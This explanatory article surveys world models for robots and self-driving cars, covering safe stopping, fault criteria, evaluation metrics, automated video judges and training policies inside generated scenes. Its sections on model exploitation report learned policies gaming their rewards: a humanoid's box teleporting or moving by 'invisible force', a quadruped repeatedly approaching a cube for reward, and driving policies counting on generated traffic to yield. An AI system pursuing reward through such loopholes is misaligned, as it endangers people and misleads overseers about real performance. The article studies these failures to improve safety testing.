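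Stopping a robot can mean holding its position, cutting its power or opening its gripper, and each is dangerous in some situations. If the arm freezes while it is pouring from a kettle, the water keeps flowing. If the gripper has trapped someone's finger, holding still keeps the finger trapped. Cutting the power may release the finger, but it may also drop the kettle or let a heavy arm sag.

Balance adds a time limit. If a robot pivots freely about its point of support, a small forward lean x₀ grows approximately as

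x(t) = x₀ cosh(t√(g/h)),

where g is gravitational acceleration and h is the height of the centre of mass. With h at 0.9 metres, a lean of one centimetre becomes about 14 centimetres after one second without correction. A two-legged robot that freezes in the middle of a step can fall in much the same way, perhaps onto the person it stopped to avoid.

How a robot can stop safely depends on what it is doing. It may need to turn a kettle upright and lower it onto the table before stopping, or finish a step and put both feet on the ground. These movements take time and need working control, so they have to start before the situation becomes critical. They also have to be possible when the main model has failed, so engineers can't rely on that model to generate them. A safety filter that intervenes during operation therefore needs more than a stop command. It also needs information about whether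 the robot is holding a load, touching a person or keeping its balance.

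## How faults are defined and measured

Engineers must be able to define and detect a fault before they can filter it out or train a model to avoid it. Baraldi and colleagues call such faults "pathologies" and set out five criteria for generated scenes and four for generated control.

| Criterion | Generated scenes | Generated control | Domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual quality | Objects are clear, with the right shape and colour | — | Both |
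| Temporal consistency | Objects keep their identity across frames and cameras, and the scene isn't frozen | — | Both |
| Condition consistency | The scene matches the prompt, boxes or other input | The robot moves the right object to the right place, the car reaches its goal, or the traffic follows the request | Both |
| Physical conformity | Motion is smooth, nothing floats, and collisions have realistic results | The car or robot avoids harmful impacts | Both |
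| Traffic adherence | Road users obey the rules unless the prompt says otherwise | Vehicles stay on the road and in the correct direction | Driving only |
| Grasp consistency | — | The gripper closes only once it is in the right position | Robots only |

Physical conformity means different things for generated scenes and control signals. A generated video of a crash satisfies the criterion if the cars behave as real cars would, but a steering command that causes a crash violates it, however realistic the crash is.

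The criteria also don't distinguish harmless faults from dangerous ones. The 2024 review *World Models* shows two parked cars disappearing from a car park between successive frames of a video from DriveDreamer, a driving model. A child disappearing from a crossing would also violate temporal consistency, but that fault is far more likely to cause a death. And because the criteria apply to one output at a time, they can't detect missing outcomes. If a child has a one-in-twenty chance of stepping into the road, a model that never generates that outcome might still pass on every video.

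### Scores for six scene generators

Baraldi and colleagues tested six scene generators against the criteria. Five generated driving scenes from nuScenes, and This&That generated 100 robot scenes. When a model needed a text prompt, a version of ChatGPT wrote a caption based on the first frame.

Two vision-language models (VLMs) scored the videos from 1 to 4, where 4 means realistic. VideoScore, a VLM fine-tuned to grade generated video, scored them on the first three criteria in the table. Qwen-72B, a general-purpose VLM, scored them on the other two.

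| Model | Frames per clip | Visual quality | Temporal consistency | Condition consistency | Physical conformity | Traffic adherence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagicDriveDiT | 129 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| Panacea | 8 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Cosmos (2025 version) | 120 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| This&That | 25 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 | — | 2.5 |
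| Open-Sora Plan | 93 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Vista | 25 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 2.3 |

Baraldi and colleagues conclude that all six fall short of realism. That is probably true, but the table has no score for real video, so it's unclear how much of the shortfall comes from the judges.

The ranking depends mostly on Qwen-72B's scores. The driving models differ by at most 0.3 points on any criterion that VideoScore scored, but by up to 0.7 on physical conformity and 0.8 on traffic adherence, which Qwen-72B scored. The review doesn't compare either judge's scores with human ratings of these videos, and it acknowledges that human annotation is still the most reliable method.

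The high scores for condition consistency don't show whether a model follows a steering command. VideoScore checks whether a video matches a text, and a caption of the first frame still fits if the scene barely changes. VideoScore can also rate how much motion a video contains, but the review doesn't report that rating, even though its definition of temporal consistency rules out static scenes.

Baraldi and colleagues suggest that short clips have an advantage because errors have less time to build up. Panacea's result fits this, but MagicDriveDiT has the longest clips and the highest average. Both models receive detailed layouts of the scene, which may matter more. Clip length, inputs and resolution all vary between models, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The evidence for robot scenes comes from a single generator.

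### Scores for robot policies

Baraldi and colleagues tested Octo and RT-1-X in SimplerEnv, a simulator that records contacts and object positions. The example sub-tasks had the form "place one object on another", while the new sub-tasks used other prepositions, such as "right of".

| Policy and sub-tasks | Moved the correct object | Grasped it | Put it on target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Octo, 288 examples | 47.9% | 46.5% | 16.0% |
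| RT-1-X, 119 examples | 16.5% | 9.1% | 1.7% |
| Octo, 75 new | 16% | 9.3% | 0% |
| RT-1-X, 75 new | 29.3% | 14.7% | 4% |

On the examples, Octo grasped the correct object almost three times as often as it placed it on target. Many of its failures therefore came after a successful grasp and would not have been counted if only grasping had been scored.

The review says that RT-1-X did better than Octo on new instructions. RT-1-X reached the target in three of 75 attempts and Octo in none, a difference that could easily be chance. All three successes came from one instruction, to put a cube to the right of a plate.

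RoboGen violated physical conformity in five of its 11 tasks (45.5%, with a 95% interval of about 21% to 72%). The rate for the other two policies was about 5%, but the two rates aren't comparable because RoboGen controlled a different robot in a different simulator and people scored its results by hand.

For driving control, the review gives examples of faults, including the collision between two cars controlled by MILE, but it has no table of scores, so it gives no fault rate for steering and braking.

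The newest model in the experiment dates from early 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of how current systems perform. The criteria are still useful.

### Fréchet video distance

Most papers on scene generation report FVD, which compares a collection of generated videos with a collection of real ones. A network called I3D, originally built to recognise human actions, turns each video into a list of numbers called features. FVD then summarises each collection by the mean μ and covariance Σ of its features:

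FVD = ‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(ΣᵣΣ_g)^½),

where r stands for real, g for generated, and Tr for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, this reduces to (μᵣ − μ_g)² + (σᵣ − σ_g)², where σ is the standard deviation. If the real videos have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and the generated ones have 6 and 1.5, the distance is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25.

Baraldi and colleagues note that FVD gives more weight to good-looking frames than to realistic motion, although using a different feature network reduces this bias. A model can therefore score well by generating sharp frames, even if a pedestrian moves implausibly from one frame to the next.

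FVD also changes very little when faults are rare. Suppose a share ε of the generated videos contains a fault that shifts their features by δ, and the generated videos otherwise match the real ones. The mean then shifts by εδ, which adds ε²‖δ‖² to the first term. For small ε, the second term also grows with ε². A fault that is ten times rarer therefore adds about a hundredth as much to the score.

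No fixed value counts as good, either. Vista scored 89.4 on nuScenes in the ReSim comparison. *VehDyn* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested it on simulated driving, where it scored 772.2 and even the reference videos scored 206.0.

### Whether the video follows the action

Arai, Ishihara and colleagues (2024), in *ACT-Bench*, measured action fidelity directly. They paired short nuScenes clips with 2,286 intended paths in nine categories, such as "curving to left" and "stopping". After a world model generated the future, a second network estimated the car's manoeuvre and path from the video. The first score is the share of videos in which the estimated manoeuvre matched the instruction. The second is the average displacement error,

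ADE = (1/T) Σₜ ‖τₜ − τ̂ₜ‖,

where τₜ is the intended position at step t, τ̂ₜ is the estimated one, and T is the number of steps.

Vista matched the instruction in 30.7% of videos, with an average displacement error of 4.50 metres. Terra, the researchers' own model, matched it in 44.1%, with an average error of 3.98 metres. When the instruction was to stop, the car ended up about four metres from the intended position in both models' videos. An error of that size matters because the car at the crossing has only 7.5 metres to spare if it brakes at once.

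The estimator identified manoeuvres in real video with 94% accuracy, so its mistakes probably explain little of the shortfall, but it may be less accurate on distorted generated video. Terra had an advantage because it receives an instruction for every frame, while Vista receives one for each round of about two seconds.

Arai and colleagues also noticed a fault that neither score captures. When they instructed the ego vehicle to stop behind another car, the car in front sometimes stopped too, which they call *causal misalignment*. The ego vehicle's path can be perfect in such a video, but a planner trained on it would learn that braking stops other traffic.

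These scores are now historical, but newer work uses the same approach. The driving tests in *CtrlWAM* (2026) compare the commanded path with the path recovered from the video, first for recorded actions and then for altered ones. The altered actions are the harder test because a model can't pass it just by copying the habits of recorded drivers.

### Whether the motion is physically possible

A car can follow the right path in a way that no real car could. Tyres limit its total acceleration to

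√(aₓ² + a_y²) ≤ μg,

where aₓ and a_y are the forward and sideways accelerations, μ is here the friction between tyre and road, and g is gravitational acceleration. From 10 metres per second, a car needs at least v²/(2μg) to stop, which is 6.4 metres on a dry road with μ = 0.8 and 12.7 metres on a slippery one with μ = 0.4. If a child steps out 10 metres ahead, the car can stop in time on the dry road but hits her at about 4.6 metres per second on the slippery one. A video that shows the dry-road stop on a slippery road may look flawless.

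Wang and colleagues tested 12 models on such effects. They connected CARLA to CarSim, a simulator that calculates tyre forces and suspension movement, and varied the vehicle, speed, manoeuvre and friction independently. They recovered the car's motion from each generated video and compared it with the simulator's records. They also ranked the models by visual quality, using two existing benchmarks.

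| Model | Rank for vehicle motion | Rank for visual quality | Frames within the friction limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrivingWorld | 1 | 9 | 68.5% |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 2 | 4 | 59.1% |
| LTX-Video 2.5 | 3 | 1 | 68.6% |
| GEM | 4 | 11 | 54.9% |
| Vista | 8 | 12 | 53.3% |
| Wan 2.2 | 9 | 3 | 59.5% |
| Reference video | — | — | 90.0% |

Across all 12 models, the rankings for visual quality and for realistic car motion have a correlation of only about 0.06, so one barely predicts the other. Ten of the models came within 20% of the reference on the car's path. On dynamics, which covers the friction limit and the response to changed conditions, the best model reached 91.6% of the reference score, and nine of the 12 reached 78% or less.

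Part of DrivingWorld's lead may come from its inputs, because the driving models received the intended path while the others received only a caption. The tests also used a single simulated vehicle with no traffic, so they don't measure how well any model predicts other road users.

Other benchmarks test cause and effect more broadly. *What-If World* (2026) has 319 test cases for driving and robot arms, covering factors such as braking intensity, gripper timing and surface friction. *MiraBench* includes the robot's action in its physics test, for example by checking whether an object falls when the robot receives a command to release it.

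### Whether the video is useful for a task

*WorldLens* (Liang, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a driving policy could operate inside generated scenes. The best open-loop driving score was 78.9%, achieved with MagicDrive-V2, the later name for MagicDriveDiT, which had the highest average in the 2025 review. In closed loop, the policy completed at most 13.5% of its route before it collided, left the road or ran out of time. In MagicDrive-V2's scenes, it completed only 12.3%.

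These figures show that good open-loop scores don't guarantee usable closed-loop scenes. It's unclear how much of the failure came from the generated scenes, because the table has no route-completion figure for the same policy in a reliable simulator.

Liang and colleagues also took detectors trained on real data and ran them on the generated videos. OpenDWM had the second-best FVD of six models but the worst score for 3D object detection. DiST-4D was best on both, so FVD gives some indication of how useful the videos are, but not a reliable one.

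*Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (2026) similarly divides robot benchmarks into closed-loop tests of task success and open-loop tests of video. In World-in-World, a closed-loop benchmark, an agent uses world models to help choose its actions. According to *KineBench* (2026), World-in-World showed that visual quality doesn't reliably correlate with task success.

Many robot benchmarks derive commands from a generated video and run them in a simulator. If the robot then fails, the video may not be at fault, because the network that derives the commands can fail on unfamiliar movements or a deformed robot arm (*RoboProbe*, 2026). KineBench avoids such a network by recovering the gripper's position and orientation from the video, and RoboProbe uses a VLM to judge the video directly. In *RoboWM-Bench* (2026), distorted robot arms caused some of the failures, and videos of human hands led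 to more successful movements than videos of robots.

Simulated success also doesn't show whether the prediction matches what a physical robot would do. *WorldOracle* (2026) compares predictions with real executions of the same actions and argues that earlier robot benchmarks don't make this comparison.

### What automated judges miss

People can't watch every generated video, so many benchmarks use VLMs as judges. *Non-penetrating World Models* (2026) compares four recent VLMs with human annotators on 269 videos, 44 of which contain a physical violation.

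| Judge | Share of violations it found | Share of its alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91% | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 81% | 92% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 59% | 70% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 55% | 71% |

The best judges are probably much better than the older Qwen model in the 2025 review, but Claude's 91% is based on only 44 violations, so its 95% interval is about 79% to 96%. The researchers also tuned the prompt on videos from their own benchmark, so the judges may do worse on other videos.

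Judges are much worse at catching faults that unfold between frames than faults visible in a single frame. *Ego2Act* (2026) inserted both kinds into first-person videos of people handling objects. Its judge caught 55% of the single-frame faults, such as a duplicated object, but only 7% to 10% of the between-frame faults, such as 1.5 seconds of missing video. It raised no false alarms on 29 unedited videos. A vanishing child is a between-frame fault, since each frame looks normal on its own.

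Yet the same judge ranked six video generators almost exactly as people did. A judge can miss most faults and still rank models correctly if it misses the same share in each. If it finds one fault in ten, a model with faults in 20% of its videos appears to have them in 2%, and a model with faults in 10% appears to have them in 1%. The order is correct, but the measured rates are a tenth of the true ones, so both models look safer than they are.

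*WMEval* (2026) also found inflated scores. People gave a game-engine reference 0.904 and the model Matrix-Game 3.0 0.505, while the automated judge gave them 0.917 and 0.732, which more than halved the gap. In *PhysicsLENS* (2026), one VLM initially gave the more physically plausible of two videos the higher score 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Each Judge Its Own Yardstick* (2026) cites evidence that judges give higher scores to output from their own model family, which could inflate results when a company uses its own model to grade its own videos.

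### A good score for a dangerous video

Suppose a model generates a four-second video of the crossing with 40 frames of 288 by 512 pixels. Everything matches the real recording, except that the child disappears halfway through. She covers 12 by 30 pixels, or 0.24% of the image, and those pixels then differ from the real ones by 80 brightness levels out of 255. The mean squared error over the video is

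80² × 0.0024 × ½ ≈ 7.8,

which gives a PSNR of about 39 decibels. Ctrl-World's best average on robot video was 23.6, so by this measure the dangerous video is excellent.

Averaging the similarity between consecutive frames also hides the fault. If the similarity is 0.99 for 38 of the 39 transitions and 0.95 for the one in which the child disappears, the average falls only from 0.99 to 0.989.

Even a judge that detects the fault may not lower the overall score enough. If it gives the video 1 for temporal consistency and 4 for each of the other four criteria, the average is 3.4, well above the score of every model in the 2025 review. If it also gives 1 for physical conformity, the average is still 2.8.

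The weight given to each type of road user can change which model ranks first. The WorldLens benchmark uses classifiers to score how realistic individual road users look. OpenDWM has the best total, 36.3%, compared with 32.0% for DreamForge, but DreamForge scores 77.1% on pedestrians and OpenDWM 56.7%. The published totals imply that pedestrians account for 10% of the score. If vehicles and pedestrians had equal weight, DreamForge would lead by 52% to 45%.

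### What a safety measure needs

A safety measure has to reflect how often a dangerous event occurs, how often the model misses it, how often the model invents it, and how bad each error is. For one kind of event, such as a child stepping out, the expected cost per prediction is

C = s·p·(1 − r) + c·(1 − p)·f,

where p is the probability of the event, r is the recall (the share of real events that the model predicts), f is the false-alarm rate, s is the harm from a missed event and c is the cost of a false alarm. An overall measure would add up C for all the events that matter.

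Suppose the event occurs once in 1,000 predictions and missing it is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

| Model | Recall | False-alarm rate | Correct predictions | Expected cost (c = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 1% | 98.95% | 0.51 |
| B | 90% | 5% | 95.0% | 0.15 |

Model A is more accurate, but Model B's expected loss is less than a third of Model A's. Recall alone would be just as misleading as accuracy alone, because a model that always predicted a collision would have perfect recall. The survivorship-bias preprint therefore tested its models on safe clips as well as real accidents.

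The *severity* of a fault depends on what it could make a car or robot do. If a child disappears from the prediction, a car may hold its speed instead of braking, whereas losing a parked car in the far corner of a car park probably changes no decision. One way to estimate severity is to run the same planner on the faulty and corrected predictions and compare the harm from its choices. For robots, a grasp score needs to be weighted by harm because it would otherwise count a dropped sponge and a dropped kettle as the same failure.

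Some existing safety ratings could favour models that fail to predict crashes. Human raters for WorldLens gave videos with sudden collisions lower scores for "behavioral safety". That makes sense for ordinary traffic, but a model that replaced every real crash with a safe ending would score better on this criterion than one that predicted the crashes correctly.

Measuring *rare-event recall* requires many rare events. An event that occurs in one of every 1,000 scenes has less than a 10% chance of appearing in 100 random scenes. To show with 95% confidence that a model misses fewer than 1% of such events, researchers need to test it on about 300 of them without a single miss. Finding that many by random sampling would take about 300,000 scenes, so researchers have to collect dangerous cases deliberately.

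The upper limit on the fault rate also depends on the judge's recall, which is the share j of existing faults that it catches. If the judge finds no faults in n videos, the 95% upper limit on the true fault rate is about 3/(n·j). For 100 videos with no faults found, the limit is about 30% if the judge catches 10% of vanishing objects and about 3% if it catches 91%.

Measuring *false alarms* requires a separate test set of safe cases. Besides ordinary driving, it should include many near misses, such as a child who runs to the kerb and stops. A model that predicts a collision whenever it sees a child would still pass a test on an empty road.

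## Training a policy inside generated scenes

A planner uses a world model's predictions to choose its next action and then discards them. A policy trained on those predictions no longer needs the world model after training, but it keeps whatever behavior it learned from the model's errors. Hou and colleagues describe a shift in robotics from using world models to check candidate actions to using them as learned simulators for training policies.

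The usual method is *reinforcement learning*, which lets a policy try actions and makes the ones that lead to high rewards more likely. Oh defines the goal as maximising the expected value of Σₜ γᵗrₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. This trial and error is slow on a real robot because people have to put objects back in place after each attempt, and it is unacceptable on a real road because a policy might have to hit pedestrians before it learns to avoid them.

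### From Dreamer to video models

The Dreamer agents add a network that predicts rewards to the recurrent state-space model. The policy acts in short predicted rollouts of H steps, and training maximises, in simplified form,

Σₕ γʰ r̂ₕ + γᴴ V(s_H),

where h runs from 0 to H − 1, r̂ₕ is the predicted reward and V is a learned estimate of all the reward that would follow the final state s_H. V makes short rollouts workable, though it can be wrong too.

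Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues note in *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026) that DreamerV3 typically relied on continued interaction with a conventional simulator, whereas DayDreamer learned directly from real-world interaction. Think2Drive (2024) applied Dreamer's approach to driving in the CARLA simulator, which is easier for a world model to imitate than real streets. For driving in general, *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes the trade-off as less interaction with the environment but greater sensitivity to the model's errors.

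Compact latents seem to lose too much detail for some real-world tasks. Amigo and colleagues trained policies for three robots, including a humanoid that had to lift a box by its handle. Policies trained on rollouts from a recurrent model like the one in DreamerV3 failed all ten real-world attempts at each task, while those trained on rollouts from a large diffusion model succeeded in eight or nine of ten.

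With such a large model, calculating how small changes in the humanoid's actions would affect the reward takes 1.5 seconds and 45.6 gigabytes of memory for a single one of the 128 parallel rollouts. Amigo and colleagues therefore used the diffusion model to generate the rollouts and the small recurrent model to estimate these effects. This took 59 milliseconds and 3.6 gigabytes for all 128 rollouts.

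### The loop step by step

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VLAW*, used the robot video model Ctrl-World to improve the policy π0.5 on five kinds of task, such as scooping peanuts into a bowl and drawing a circle. Their loop works as follows:

1. Collect real data. People demonstrate each task 25 times to give the policy a reasonable start. The robot then makes 50 attempts of its own per task, and the researchers label each as a success or a failure.
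2. Fit the world model. Ctrl-World trains on these attempts, mixed with its original training data so that it doesn't overfit to a few scenes.
3. Generate rollouts. The policy makes 500 attempts per task inside Ctrl-World, each starting from a real image.
4. Score them. A vision-language model, fine-tuned on the labelled real attempts, looks at 16 frames from each video. An attempt counts as a success only if the model gives that answer a probability above 0.8.
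5. Update the policy. It trains on the successful attempts, both real and generated, and ignores the failures.
6. Return to reality. The updated policy makes 50 new real attempts per task, which begin the next round. The researchers ran two rounds.

In the fifth step, the policy imitates its own successes. Guo and colleagues show that this approximates reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π_ref. The best policy under such a penalty is

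π*(a | o) ∝ π_ref(a | o) · exp(A(o, a)/β),

where A measures how much better action a is than the reference policy's average, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If failure costs enough, the weight on failed attempts falls to zero.

Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *World-Gymnast*, also learn from failures. Their policy makes eight generated attempts from the same starting image, and attempt i receives the score

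Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ)/σ,

where rᵢ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two attempts succeed, each gets about +1.62 and each failure gets −0.54. Training then makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely. A false success gets the same +1.62 as a real one.

### Results on real robots

The table compares policies trained by imitation with policies trained in a world model. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also used reinforcement learning in a video model, and the table includes two robots from that paper.

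| Study | Real test | Imitation | World model | Real data | Source of reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Five tasks, 50 trials each | 75.2% | 86.8% | 25 demonstrations and 100 attempts per task | Fine-tuned vision-language model |
| Sharma and colleagues | Four tasks, 50 trials each | 28.5% | 67.5% | Public robot recordings | GPT-4o |
| Jiang and colleagues, Panda arm | Three tasks, 30 trials each | 51.1% | 80.0% | — | Separate classifier |
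| Jiang and colleagues, Piper arm | Three tasks, 30 trials each | 15.5% | 28.9% | — | Separate classifier |
| Amigo and colleagues, humanoid | One task, 10 trials | 70% | 80% | 20.9 hours | Network trained on human labels |

The first row is the best evidence that generated rollouts help, because the imitation policy had learned from the same number of real attempts. The gain of 11.6 points has a 95% interval of about 5 to 18 points, based on the number of trials. Before training on any of the robot's own attempts, the success rate was 46.0%, so real attempts alone account for 29 points of the 41-point total gain. After one round, the policy trained with generated data reached 74.4%, about what the imitation policy reached after two. The generated data therefore saved roughly one round, or 250 real attempts across the five tasks.

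Sharma and colleagues' average combines tasks with very different gains. The success rate for putting a toy eggplant into a sink rose from 4% to 72%, and for putting it into a basket from 8% to 78%. The rate for opening a drawer rose from 40% to 58%, while the rate for closing it stayed at 62%. Most of the gain came from tasks the original policy nearly always failed.

They also tried imitating successful generated attempts, much as Guo and colleagues did, but this raised the average to only about 29%. One likely reason for the difference is that Guo and colleagues' world model had trained on the policy's own failures at the same tasks, so fewer of its generated successes were false.

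On the humanoid, the difference between eight and seven successes in ten attempts could easily be chance.

Driving has much less public evidence. *X-World 1.6* (2026), which describes a later version of XPeng's model, reports that the training loop has run from start to finish and that internal road testers saw improvements, but it gives no figures from those road tests. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* reports safer driving in 1,000 simulated test scenes after reinforcement learning. If the world model used for training also generated those scenes, the test, like the training, could reward the policy for exploiting the model's errors.

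### How a policy exploits the model

Model exploitation means a policy gains predicted reward from the world model's errors rather than from better behaviour. It requires no intent, because training reinforces whatever scores well. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) points out that policy training can reveal errors that passive validation misses. Validation usually replays recorded actions, while a policy in training tries new ones.

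The policy controlling Amigo and colleagues' humanoid exploited two such errors. In one, the policy moved the hand into a lifting pose and the box teleported into its grasp. In the other, the hand stayed well away from the box and pulled it closer with what the researchers call an "invisible force". Both behaviors earned a high predicted reward but would not move a real box.

A policy can also exploit the reward itself. In another task, a four-legged robot had to push a cube into a goal, and one policy learned to repeatedly approach the cube and back away because each approach earned a small reward.

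A growing gap between predicted and actual success is a warning sign of exploitation. Jiang and colleagues saw the success rate in their world model keep rising while the rate in the LIBERO simulator, their target environment, lagged behind. But exploitation doesn't always ruin a policy. According to *PlayWorld* (2026), several baseline policies partly collapsed into nonsensical actions that earned high predicted rewards, yet often still worked well on the real robot. The researchers suggest that varied rollouts may have made the policies more robust. They also warn that exploitation can gradually lower real success while predicted success rises.

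### How much a small error can cost

A standard result limits how far a world model can misjudge a policy. Suppose the reward at each step lies between 0 and R, and the model's distribution over next states differs from the true one by at most ε in *total variation*, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two assign to any event. If the rewards are otherwise correct, the predicted value of a policy differs from its real value by at most

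γεR/(1 − γ)².

The probability that the model and reality diverge at any given step is at most ε. One divergence can reduce the total discounted reward by at most R/(1 − γ), the difference between receiving the full reward forever and receiving nothing. Summing the discounted chances of divergence over all future steps contributes another factor of γ/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.001 and R = 1, the bound is 9.9 and the maximum value is 100. A one-in-1,000 error per step can distort the value by almost a tenth of the maximum. The policy that scores highest in the model can be worse than the truly best policy by up to twice the bound, or 19.8.

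The bound is usually loose because it assumes that every divergence permanently turns the best possible future into the worst. Most errors, such as a slightly wrong shade of tarmac, don't affect the reward. The bound also requires ε to hold in every state the policy might reach, which nobody can check for a model of real streets. If ε covers exact pixel values, it will be close to 1 for any video model, making the bound uninformative.

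Leaving out crashes, however, can bring the error close to the largest the bound allows. Suppose a car earns a reward of 1 per step until it hits a child, and nothing afterwards, with a discount factor of 0.99. If the real chance of a collision is one in 1,000 per step and the model never generates one, the total-variation error is exactly 0.001. The model predicts a value of 100, but the real value is 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.999), or about 91, so the overestimate is about 9.

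The bound also shows why long horizons are risky. With γ = 0.9, where only about the next ten steps matter, the same per-step error can distort the value by at most 0.09 out of a maximum of 10 (less than 1%). With γ = 0.999, the limit rises to 999 out of 1,000, so the bound guarantees almost nothing.

### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

The bound allows errors in either direction, but choosing the highest score favours overestimates. Suppose 100 plans are equally good and their predicted scores contain independent, normally distributed errors. The highest score exceeds the true value by about 2.5 standard deviations on average. If every plan is worth 50 and the errors have a standard deviation of 4, the highest score averages about 60.

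With ten plans, the average excess is about 1.5 standard deviations, and with 1,000 it is about 3.2. When the plans differ in quality, part of the top plan's lead is real. In policy training, similar actions also tend to share errors, so 100 near-identical plans inflate the score less than 100 independent ones. But shared errors let training move step by step towards situations where the model's scores are far too high.

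### Remedies and their costs

**Short rollouts** give errors less time to build up. Jiang and colleagues start some rollouts just before the difficult part of a task, such as the point where the policy typically fails. On two groups of LIBERO tasks, this modestly raised average success, from 79.7% to 82.5%. However, someone has to choose a suitable starting point for each task, and short rollouts can hide the final goal. The policy that kept approaching the cube and backing away was trained on 64-step episodes, and Amigo and colleagues had to double that length to train a usable version.

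An **ensemble** is a set of separately trained world models whose scores engineers can average. If five models make independent errors, averaging reduces the excess in the 100-plan example from 2.5 standard deviations to 1.1. If the models share half of the error variance, the excess falls only to 1.9. Models trained on the same safe recordings may all leave out the same crash, and averaging can't correct that. Five video models also take about five times as much compute to train and run as one. Guo and colleagues, Sharma and colleagues, and Jiang and colleagues all trained their policies in one world model at a time, so their results provide no evidence about ensembles. Amigo and colleagues averaged ten value estimates but didn't test the effect of averaging.

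Another approach is to subtract a **penalty for uncertainty** from the predicted reward:

r̃ = r̂ − λu,

where u measures the model's uncertainty and λ sets the size of the penalty. *HaWMPO* (2026) follows a similar idea by penalising action segments in which the generated video is badly wrong. The difficulty is that a model can be wrong without being uncertain. Amigo and colleagues sampled eight futures for each humanoid recording and divided their spread by the actual error. The ratio was 0.665 for the diffusion model and only 0.275 for the small recurrent one, which they describe as "confidently wrong". A large λ also discourages useful actions that happen to be unfamiliar.

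*DreamerAD* (2026) limits a driving policy's exploration to paths near a predefined set of good ones. This keeps the policy where the world model's predictions are more reliable, but it may prevent the policy from learning an emergency swerve that isn't in the set.

The best evidence is for using fresh real data. Jiang and colleagues compared two world models that had each learned from 2,500 attempts in LIBERO. One used only attempts by the original policy, while the other replaced 1,000 of them with attempts by the partly trained policy. The policy trained with the first model succeeded in 77.5% of attempts, and the policy trained with the second succeeded in 82.5%. Adding 1,000 attempts by the original policy to an initial 1,500 raised success by only 1.7 points, so the source of the data mattered more than the amount.

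Training a world model on a policy's real attempts also makes it less likely to predict success where the policy failed. Guo and colleagues replayed 20 failed interactions in a version of Ctrl-World trained only on expert demonstrations, and it wrongly predicted success in 11. After training on the policy's own attempts, it made that error in only one. It also became slightly worse at predicting real successes, getting 26 of 30 right, down from 28. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) also alternates between refining its policy and its world model, and reports gains of 36.7% and 26.6% on two real tasks after two rounds.

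To remove the humanoid's exploits, Amigo and colleagues ran the exploiting policies on the real robot, recorded the results and retrained the world model. This took seven rounds and added 4.4 hours of recordings to the original 16.5. In the published examples, the retrained model no longer showed the box moving by itself. The drawback is that a real robot has to run a policy already known to behave wrongly.

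**Separately trained reward models** keep the world model from scoring its own output, but they can still accept failed attempts as successes. When Guo and colleagues asked their vision-language model for a simple yes or no, it accepted eight of 18 failed attempts. They therefore introduced the 0.8 threshold, which reduced false successes. Jiang and colleagues got about the same final performance with a small image classifier as with a large vision-language model, which made rollouts about three times slower. In World-VLA-Loop, the world model also predicts the reward, so an error in its latents could affect both the video and the score.

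Even an accurate reward model protects only against scoring errors, not against errors in the generated scene. If the world model shows a box rising without being touched, a reward model that checks whether the box has risen will correctly score it as risen.

### Traffic that always yields and grasps without contact

A driving policy will probably exploit generated scenes by relying on other people to avoid crashes. Suppose a car is waiting to turn into a busy road, and every approaching driver in the generated traffic brakes for it. This could easily result from survivorship bias in the training data. RoXDrive, the public research method that *X-World 1.6* describes, rewards safety, progress, comfort and staying centred in the lane. If everyone always yields, pulling out never reduces the safety reward, while waiting reduces the progress reward, so training favours pulling out.

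In robotics, the likely exploit is a task that succeeds without the necessary contact, as with the humanoid's teleporting box. A program that tracks the fingers and the box could flag any video in which the box moves before the fingers touch it. The driving exploit is much harder to detect. Real drivers often yield, so each video looks normal, and the only error is in how often the generated drivers yield.

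Real trials also expose the two exploits at very different rates. A grasp without contact fails on the first attempt. If one real driver in 1,000 doesn't brake, the car would have to pull out about 3,000 times to have a 95% chance of encountering a driver who doesn't brake, and that encounter could be fatal.

The humanoid's remedy doesn't work for driving, because nobody can responsibly send a policy that exploits its world model's errors into traffic to collect its failures. Ordinary driving data rarely contains such failures, so engineers have to get them from accident recordings, conventional simulators or tests on closed tracks with dummy vehicles. For robots, a padded workspace and a force limit can make the failures safe enough to collect, but only while people stay out of reach.

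## Testing a policy in generated scenes

Engineers also run finished policies inside world models to test how well the policies drive or handle objects. The policy doesn't learn during such a test, so it can't adapt to the world model's errors as a policy in training does. But those errors can still change the result, which a company may use to decide whether a car or robot is ready to operate around people.

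### How the test runs

A closed-loop test at the crossing starts with about a second of camera video and then repeats a short cycle:

1. The driving policy receives the latest frames and outputs steering and braking for the next fraction of a second.
2. The world model receives these commands and generates what each camera would show next.
3. The policy receives the generated frames as if they came from real cameras, and the cycle starts again.

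The test ends when the car has passed the crossing, stopped or hit something. A person or a program then scores the video. NVIDIA argues that testing driving policies in rare, dangerous situations requires simulation that is interactive as well as scalable.

A policy's score in a generated scene depends on the world model and the scorer as well as the policy. If a test meant to include a child in the road records no collision, the policy may have braked, the world model may have left the child out, or the scorer may have missed the collision.

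When a developer says that a simulator "works", the claim can mean several things, which need different evidence.

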